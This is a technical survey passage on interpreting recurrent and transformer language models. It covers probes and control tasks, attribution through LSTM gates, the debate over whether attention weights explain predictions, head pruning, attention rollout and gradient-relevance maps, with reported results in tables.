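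The best-known readable cell comes from *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The team trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews one byte at a time, without sentiment labels. They then trained a logistic regression on the model's final memory vector and found that one unit stood out. A threshold on this unit alone classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

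The small difference shows that the other units add little to this one, though they could still duplicate its information about sentiment. Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text, which produced mostly positive reviews at 1 and mostly negative reviews at −1. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures because it shows that the unit affects the output.

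A single unit's activity doesn't show how the network updates its estimate. Other researchers studied these updates using fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found a line of fixed points in sentiment classifiers. Each positive or negative word moves the state along the line, where it stays until the next relevant word. The line need not line up with any single cell.

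### Training a probe

Probes can find information that is spread over many cells. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used them to study how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The researchers ran the model on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb, and saved the hidden state, memory and three gates of both layers at every word. They labelled each vector as singular or plural, according to the main verb, and trained a separate classifier for each of the ten kinds of vector.

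On new sentences, the probe for the second layer's memory was right 91% of the time when the model preferred the correct verb, but only 65% of the time when it preferred the wrong one. The team then trained a separate probe for each word position and tested it at every other position. Probes trained at the subject worked poorly later in the sentence, but probes trained on the words between the subject and verb worked at one another's positions. The model apparently represented number one way at the subject and another way afterwards, so the same direction in a recurrent state can change its meaning within a few words, even though the state has the same units at every step.

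High accuracy may also come from the probe itself. With enough training data, a flexible classifier can memorise which words are nouns, even if the vectors do little more than identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by assigning every distinct word a random part of speech, which it kept in all contexts. They trained the same kind of probe on the real and the random labels and defined

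$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Their vectors came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that process text in both directions.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

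The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one can memorise nearly everything. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but more selective (31.4). The first-layer probe may have been more accurate only because words are easier to identify there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. A random label depends on the identity of the word, so the control task is easier when the vectors clearly encode that identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure reflects how hard the labels are to learn as well as the probe's final accuracy.

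Researchers still use control tasks and choose them to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the suspected shortcut was a state's position in the model's written reasoning. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed it.

### Testing whether the network uses the information

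Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Elman's network kept details of earlier clauses that its task did not require, and a probe could have decoded them even if the output did not depend on them.

Giulianelli and colleagues therefore used their probes to adjust the model's hidden state and memory just after the subject, then let the model process the rest of the sentence. It chose the correct verb much more often. This shows that the adjusted directions can influence which verb the model chooses, although it may normally rely on other directions as well.

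Researchers often test dependence by deleting the probe's direction. If $w$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)w.$$

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this is not enough. Suppose a network stores the same value $y$ twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that direction leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe can still read $y$. If performance does not change, the network may be using the second copy. If it collapses, the network depended on the first copy, even though $y$ was still available in the second.

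Jiang tested small transformers, LSTMs and other sequence models on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets. After he removed one direction from a model's activations, a newly trained probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 cases. He then kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance, a technique that Elazar and colleagues had used in 2021 and called amnesic probing. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

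Deleting the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from the deletion alone, but the directions removed to erase the labelled property may also carry other information the model needs. A large drop in performance is therefore good evidence that the model uses something in those directions, but weaker evidence that it uses the labelled property itself. The method also covers only information that a linear probe can read.

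### Attribution through gates

Probes test what the hidden state encodes, whereas attribution methods estimate which input words produced the output. Gradient saliency, an attribution method, can be used in a recurrent network, but the gradient must pass back through every step between the output and the word. In a simple recurrent network, each step multiplies the gradient by the recurrent weights and the slope of the tanh, so it tends to shrink towards zero or grow very large. An LSTM reduces this problem because the gradient along its memory cell is multiplied only by the forget gates. With a forget gate of 0.99, 61% of the gradient remains after 50 steps, but with a gate of 0.9 only 0.5% does.

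This fading is partly faithful to the network, since the forget gates shrink the stored content by the same factor. The gates cause a more serious error because their slope is $f(1-f)$, which is only about 0.02 when a gate is at 0.98. A word that kept a gate open can therefore be crucial to the prediction and still receive almost no gradient.

Relevance propagation passes the output score backward in shares that add up to the total, instead of using gradients. It can split a sum according to the size of each term, but there is no obvious way to split a product. For example, if a gate of 0.5 multiplies a memory of 4 to contribute 2 to the next state, setting either factor to zero removes the whole contribution. In 2017, Arras and colleagues assigned all the relevance to the value being multiplied and none to the gate. This rule makes relevance easy to pass backward, but it gives none to a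 word that acts only through a gate.

Decomposition methods use the fact that the memory is a sum. Starting from an empty memory, repeated substitution gives

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big)\odot i_t\odot g_t.$$

Each term is the content added at one word, reduced by all the later forget gates. The terms do not completely separate the words' contributions, because the gates and the new content at each step also depend on earlier words.

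Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in 2018. The analyst chooses a phrase, such as "not good", and the method splits every state into $h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from the phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. It carries both parts through each update and assigns the products of gates and content to one or the other. The phrase can then receive a negative score even if "good" alone has a positive one. The gate functions and the tanh do not split neatly into two parts, so the method approximates each word's share, and a different convention would give different scores.

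### Attention in recurrent translation

Early neural translation systems showed the limits of a single state especially clearly. One recurrent network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a fixed-size vector, and another, the decoder, produced the translation from it. Sutskever and colleagues found in 2014 that reversing the source sentence improved the results. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that this helped by placing the first source words close to the first translated words. In their own experiments, LSTMs learned short dependencies before long ones.

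Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed the bottleneck in 2014 by keeping the encoder's state at every source word. For each output word, a small network scores each encoder state against the decoder's previous state. As in a transformer, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and the decoder receives the weighted average of the encoder states.

Attention was meant to improve the translation of long sentences, but its weights also gave researchers a table with a row for each translated word and a column for each source word. For English and French, the large weights were mostly on the diagonal, except where the word order differed, as between "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne". The table looked like the word alignments that earlier translation systems had computed explicitly.

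The resemblance made it easy to interpret each weight as the importance of a source word, but researchers later disputed this. The encoder processed the sentence in both directions, so the state at "Area" could also contain information about "European" and every other word. A large weight therefore shows which state the decoder drew on, but not which words the information in that state came from.

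## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

After attention succeeded in translation, researchers added it to recurrent networks for many other tasks. They often presented a heat map of the weights over the input text as an explanation of the output. In 2019, three papers tested whether such maps are faithful and reached different conclusions, partly because they used different criteria for an explanation.

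Most of the dispute concerned one kind of model, a text classifier built from a bidirectional LSTM. One LSTM processes the text forwards and another backwards, and their two states at word $i$ together form the vector $h_i$. A single attention layer scores these vectors, and the output layer receives their weighted average:

$$e_i = v\cdot\tanh(Wh_i+b), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k\exp(e_k)}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_i\alpha_ih_i\Big).$$

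The parameters $v$, $W$, $b$ and $\theta$ are learned during training. If the task includes a second text, such as a question about a passage, an encoding of that text adds another term inside the tanh, which is why this form is called additive attention. Unlike a transformer, the classifier has only one set of attention weights to display.

### Correlation, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

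In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two conditions for faithful attention weights. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested seven binary classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and diagnoses in hospital notes, as well as question answering and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

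For the first condition, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left that word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and around 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested a model without recurrence, which processes each word separately before the attention layer. The table shows average values of τ for six of the data sets, with a range where the classes differ.

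| Data set | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrence | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
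| SNLI (inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is arbitrary, which lowers τ. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same words should also lower τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, with SNLI as the only exception for leave-one-out.

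For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the LSTM states fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights 100 times changed this probability by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights $\alpha'$ as different as possible from the original ones that leave the output almost unchanged:

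$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha',\alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y',\hat y)\le\epsilon.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights and can't exceed 0.69. The total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the predicted probabilities, which the search limited to $\epsilon$ = 0.01 for classification. For the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Many other examples came close to the maximum divergence. Positive diagnoses of diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in those notes identify the disease almost on their own.

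### Erasing the most attended states

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They checked only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of what those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and recomputed the output. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some models applied their final attention layer to words and others to sentences.

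In the recurrent models with sentence-level attention, erasing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of the test documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class. The unchanged predictions are weaker evidence against attention than they seem, because a document about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

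Serrano and Smith erased vectors one at a time until the model's predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, erasing the vectors with the highest attention weights first should change the class in few steps. Ordering the vectors by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight usually took fewer steps. In all 16 models with an encoder (the layers that combine each word with its context), the gradient order was faster at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower. Some models' predictions did not change until nearly every vector had been erased.

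Word-level models needed fewer erasures to change their decision when a convolution over two neighbours on each side replaced the recurrent encoder, and far fewer when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. Jain and Wallace's correlations had also improved without recurrence. Both results suggest that much of the problem comes from the recurrent layers before the attention layer.

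### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. An attention layer is trained together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand don't come from any trained model. The search also treated each text separately, which gave it a lot of freedom because an average IMDB review has 179 weights and the model combines them into a single number.

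Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all. They trained versions that gave every word equal weight and compared the F1 scores, which reflect both missed positive cases and false alarms. On the two news data sets, the score fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped those data sets, arguing that attention doesn't explain a prediction if the model doesn't need it.

The next test measured how much attention weights vary across eight models trained normally from different random starts. The weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely on negative diabetes cases, which makes the adversarial weights for those cases less remarkable.

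Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve the simpler network's predictions.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
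| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't establish which words the LSTM relied on. A person could also mark the informative words in a review without knowing anything about the LSTM.

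The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test. Instead of altering weights one text at a time, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to reproduce the original model's predictions with different attention, using the loss

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

Here $a$ is the new model, $b$ is the original, and KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original's. On all four data sets, the new model matched the original's F1 score with an average JSD above 0.4. This supports Jain and Wallace's main claim, although their separate search for each text had exaggerated how easily attention can change.

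The simple network mostly performed poorly when it used the adversarial weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter took as evidence that ordinary attention captures something the adversary loses. The diabetes result is less convincing than the others because they used a higher $\lambda$ for this comparison than in their best diabetes adversary, and at that setting the adversary's own F1 score had already dropped to 0.690.

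Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that an explanation must be the only one, arguing that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Whether this answers Jain and Wallace depends on what someone claims from the heat map. If a review contains both "terrible" and "waste", either word may be enough for a negative prediction, and two maps that highlight different words can both be right. But concluding from a large weight on "waste" that the prediction depended on that word is a stronger claim, and an equally good map that doesn't highlight "waste" counts against it. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that requiring a single explanation is reasonable when the aim is a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs.

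### How different weights give the same output

As in the translation models, each state of a bidirectional LSTM can mix in information from the whole text, but the heat map shows the state's weight over a single word. Because the output layer is linear before the final $\sigma$, each state has its own score $\theta\cdot h_i$, and the model averages these scores using the attention weights. For example, suppose the text is "The plot was dull" and negative scores favour classifying the review as negative.

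| | The | plot | was | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Swapped weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Scores without recurrence | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Scores of the LSTM states | −1 | −3 | −4 | −4 |

Without recurrence, swapping the weights changes the average from −2.8 to −0.4 and the probability of a positive review from 0.06 to 0.40. In the LSTM, the state at "was" already contains the effect of "dull", so both sets of weights give an average of −3.6 and a probability of 0.03. The second heat map highlights "was", although "dull" is still the reason for the prediction.

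Even without mixing, very different attention weights can produce the same output. If three vectors have scores of −4, 0 and −2, equal weights on the first two give an average of −2, and so does putting all the weight on the third. The two sets of weights share no positions, so their JSD is at its maximum. The final $\sigma$ can also hide large differences in score. Scores of −5 and −10 give probabilities of 0.007 and 0.00005, which count as the same output under Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01.

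Swapping attention weights can also give the output layer inputs unlike those it saw in training. That layer learned from averages that the trained attention layer produced, and training did not determine how it should respond to others. The output may therefore change because the input is unfamiliar, or stay the same by coincidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which accepts only the kinds of intervention that the model's training covered.

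### Tasks that depend on attention

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) measured how much retraining matters when attention weights are replaced with equal ones. On IMDB, a model trained with equal weights lost 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, while imposing equal weights on a model already trained with attention lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. For translation on one data set, the corresponding losses were 10.4 and 29.4 points of BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations. Much of the loss from replacing the weights therefore disappears if the model can adapt to the new ones.

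Vashishth and colleagues argued that the dispute had focused on the wrong tasks. They wrote that in a classifier with only one input text, attention works like a gate that scales each state, and is not essential to the model. With two texts, making the attention weights equal reduced accuracy much more. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 75.7% to about 34%, close to chance for three classes, even with retraining.

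The structure of their inference model largely explains this drop. Its classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence's states, so the second sentence can influence the answer only through the weights, and making the weights equal removes that influence. The result shows that the model needs its attention layer, not that the words with the largest weights caused the answer.

They also asked people whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, people usually said yes, both for film reviews and for questions about short artificial stories. With shuffled weights, the review classifier was still right 84% of the time, compared with 24% for the question-answering model. So people found the review classifier's attention plausible even though its predictions hardly depended on it.

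### Saliency methods as the alternative

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) questioned the purpose of the debate. The goal in most of the papers was to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradients, relevance propagation and word removal are designed for this, and they usually account for the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. Attention weights take less computation to obtain, but gradient methods often need only one additional backward pass.

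Bastings and Filippova point out that the gradient alone measures only sensitivity, as in image saliency maps. Multiplying it by the word's vector estimates the word's contribution to the output:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\cdot x_i.$$

They cite evidence that saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did in translation, the task where attention had looked most like an explanation. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them.

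Saliency methods have problems of their own, as the randomisation tests on image classifiers showed. Removing a word can create an unnatural text, and a list of word scores can't express how words interact. Disagreement with a saliency method therefore doesn't prove that attention is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of attribution methods. They objected that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal. This weakens Jain and Wallace's correlation experiment, but not their experiments with altered weights.

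Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, avoided the need for a reference method by deriving the explanations mathematically for a transformer-like classifier with one attention layer. With a single head, its output is $f=\sum_t\alpha_tu_t$, where $u_t=w\cdot v_t$ is the effect of token $t$'s value $v_t$ through the final linear layer $w$. The gradient with respect to the token's vector is then

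$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\left(W_v^\top w+\frac{u_t-f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^\top q\right).$$

$W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys, and $q$ is the query of the class token. The first term comes from changing the token's value. The second comes from changing its key, which changes its attention weight. Increasing that weight raises the output only if $u_t$ is above the current average $f$.

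The whole gradient is proportional to the attention weight $\alpha_t$, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate in simple models. But the attention weight does not include $u_t$. A token with $u_t=0$ adds nothing to the output, however much attention it receives, and a token with a negative $u_t$ lowers the score even though its weight is positive. LIME is a method that removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the outputs. Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximate formula for LIME that also depends on the product $\alpha_tu_t$. Their model has no feed-forward layers, so the exact formulas do not apply to full transformers.

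### Large transformers

Two of these objections also apply to transformers. After the first layer, each token's vector can contain information from other tokens, so a weight on a position is not a weight on a word. The weight also does not reflect the content of the value it multiplies. But the finding that altering the weights hardly matters does not carry over. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT, performance fell substantially, even on tasks with one input text. This is unsurprising because attention is BERT's only way of moving information between positions.

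Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested attention averaged over all heads and layers in language models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. Two models showed no significant improvement, a third improved at short distances but worsened at longer ones, and the largest may have worsened, though that result rests on two random seeds. The experiment is weak evidence about attention in general because the increase was small in absolute terms, from about 0.011 to between 0.013 and 0.014 per token, and they confirmed it only at a distance of five tokens.

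They also argue that how quickly attention fades with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts. But in their clearest comparison, OPT-1.3B's attention faded less than LLaMA-3.2-1B's, and OPT-1.3B retrieved distant facts more often (84% against 58.5%).

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, obtained a more useful result by treating the heads separately. Simple averages give every head the same importance, including heads that mostly attend to unrelated text or to attention sinks. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ and scores a passage $s$ as

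$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that the head gives to the passage while the model generates its response. To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of the input in 2,000 examples, 32 times each, and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the response's probability.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new response, and better than a gradient baseline. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Once trained, AT2 scored a response in less than half the time of one forward pass.

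*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) suggests why this can work in models that process images and text. Attention weights control how much of each image region's value reaches the generated text, so they should partly track the effect of removing the region. But they don't capture the region's other effects, such as its influence on the attention weights themselves. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines query-key similarities with gradients, which add information about how the attention output affects the prediction. AT2 gets that information from its removal experiments, so its success shows that attention weights can help predict a token's influence once someone has measured which heads are reliable.

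## Combining attention across heads and layers

The base version of BERT has 144 sets of attention weights, one for each of the 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, whereas the text classifiers in the 2019 dispute had only one set. Each set is a table with a weight for every pair of tokens, so an input of 128 tokens produces about 2.4 million weights. The tables in one layer also do not connect directly to those in the next, because value vectors, the residual stream and a feed-forward layer come between them. Researchers first studied single heads, then looked for ways to combine all the tables into one score per token.

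### Heads that follow grammar

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark et al. (2019) treated each of BERT's attention heads as a simple classifier that predicted, for any word, the other word to which it gave the most weight. They compared these predictions with grammatical annotations of newspaper text, and with a baseline that always chose the word a fixed distance away.

| Relation | Best head (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
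|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations | 34.5 | 26.3 |

No single head captured grammar as a whole. Picking the best of 144 heads also inflates the scores, so the small gains mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 40 points. Another head linked a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main word and 69% for a hand-written set of rules.

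Much of the attention had no grammatical role. In layers 6 to 10, over half the attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The gradient with respect to those weights was very small, so Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply.

### Removing heads

A head's attention can match a grammatical relation even when the model doesn't need that head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) tested whether models need individual heads by setting the output of one head at a time to zero. In a large translation transformer, removing a head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention, and in four of those cases the translations improved.

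They then removed many heads together, starting with those whose removal should matter least according to the gradient. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and about 40% of BERT's, before performance noticeably fell. Some layers needed several heads. Keeping only the best head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered BLEU by 13.6 points from a baseline of 36.

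Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed far more heads by continuing to train the encoder during pruning. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and added a penalty for open gates. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word or followed a grammatical relation tended to survive longest. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence.

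Michel and colleagues removed heads without changing the other weights, so their result shows how much the trained model depends on its heads. Voita and colleagues allowed the remaining heads to take over the functions of those removed, so their result shows how few heads the task requires. Neither result proves that a removable head did nothing, since another head may duplicate its function.

Theoretical work offers reasons for this redundancy. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing a layer's key dimensions among several heads reduces interference between relations stored in superposition, as long as the heads don't become too small. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), about one head per hidden feature of the data is enough, and any extra heads attend to irrelevant tokens.

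### Weighting by the size of the value

Attention weights also ignore what they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output as

$$y_t=\sum_s a_{ts}f(x_s), \qquad f(x)=W_O(W_Vx+b_V).$$

The matrix $W_V$ produces the value, and $W_O$ converts it into the vector $f(x_s)$, which the head multiplies by the attention weight $a_{ts}$ and adds to the residual stream. Researchers later named this half of the head the OV circuit. One measure of a token's contribution is the length $\|a_{ts}f(x_s)\|$. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.5 gives 0.4, whereas a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 gives 0.8, so the token with less attention contributes more.

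In BERT, the separator token's attention weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights usually multiplied short vectors and contributed little. This supports the suggestion that large attention weights on this token do nothing. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not systematically lower.

Kobayashi and colleagues then extracted word alignments from a German-English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate fell from 29.8% with attention weights alone to 25.0% with vector lengths. Two older statistical aligners, fast_align and GIZA++, had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The attention results came from matching each source word to the word the decoder had just received. Matching it to the word the decoder was about to produce raised the error rate to 41.4% even with vector lengths, so reading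 an attention map also requires knowing which word each row describes.

Vector length does not capture direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may support or oppose the predicted class. The measure also covers only one attention layer and does not include the feed-forward layers or the earlier mixing of tokens.

### Attention rollout

To trace that mixing, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, multiplied the attention tables of successive layers. They averaged the heads in layer $\ell$ into one matrix $W_\ell$, and added the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part of each vector that bypasses attention through the residual stream:

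$$A_\ell = 0.5W_\ell+0.5I, \qquad \text{rollout}=A_LA_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

Take two tokens and two layers, in a model where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. The first token always attends to itself, so its row is (1, 0). The second token's weights are (0.6, 0.4) in layer one and (0.2, 0.8) in layer two. Averaging with the identity turns them into (0.3, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.9), and the rollout for the second token is

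$$\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.37&0.63\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last layer alone gives the first token a weight of 0.2. Rollout gives it 0.37, of which 0.27 comes from information that layer one had already mixed into the second token.

The equal split between attention and the residual stream is an assumption. If the residual stream carried 90% of each vector, the first token would receive only 0.08. The true proportion depends on the vectors, which rollout does not use.

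Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow from a token's final vector back to each input. In the example, 0.1 can flow to the first token directly and 0.3 through the second, for a total of 0.4. Lopardo and colleagues cite a proof that attention flow, unlike raw attention, gives Shapley values, at least within a layer. Shapley values are a standard way to divide a total fairly among contributors, but the total here is flow through the attention graph, not the model's output. The computation for attention flow also grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while rollout's grows with the square.

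To test rollout and flow, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and recorded the change in the prediction. The average rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Raw attention in the first layer, where information from different tokens has not yet mixed, reached 0.69. For a sentiment model based on BERT, they compared each method with gradients instead, and no correlation exceeded 0.14.

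Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in decoders, because later tokens can attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. *AtMan* (2023) reports poor results when rollout is adapted to generative models. AtMan's method suppresses attention to one token at a time and measures the effect on the output. On questions about text passages, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan. On images, rollout produced large artefacts at the last two patches.

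Rollout ignores values, feed-forward layers and the sign of each contribution. It also ignores the target class, so it produces the same map for "cat" and "dog" when a photograph shows both. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a summary of attention, not the exact evolution of the hidden states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it in the same narrow way, as a direct reading of how a vision transformer routes information to its class token. Because rollout needs only one matrix per layer, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) could also apply it to a recurrent design in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*.

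### Gradients and relevance for a chosen class

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights with scores for a chosen class. For each head $h$, they computed the gradient $\nabla A_{\ell h}$ of the class score with respect to the attention weights, and a relevance score $R_{\ell h}$ for each weight. The matrix for a layer with $H$ heads is

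$$\bar A_\ell=I+\frac{1}{H}\sum_h(\nabla A_{\ell h}\odot R_{\ell h})^+,$$

where the plus sign means that negative entries become zero.

The relevance scores come from relevance propagation, which researchers had earlier adapted to LSTMs. The shares of the output that this method assigns can become extremely large at skip connections, where the model adds a layer's output to the residual stream. If the two branches contribute 100 and −99 to a sum of 1, they receive 100 and −99 units of relevance. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the shares to prevent this.

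They compared the methods on a vision transformer and 50,000 ImageNet photographs by masking pixels in order of relevance and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. With a good map, accuracy falls quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when the least relevant are masked first.

| Method | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
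|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Relevance propagation with rules for ReLU networks | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Relevance of heads in the last layer only | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Gradients and relevance combined | 17.03 | 54.16 |

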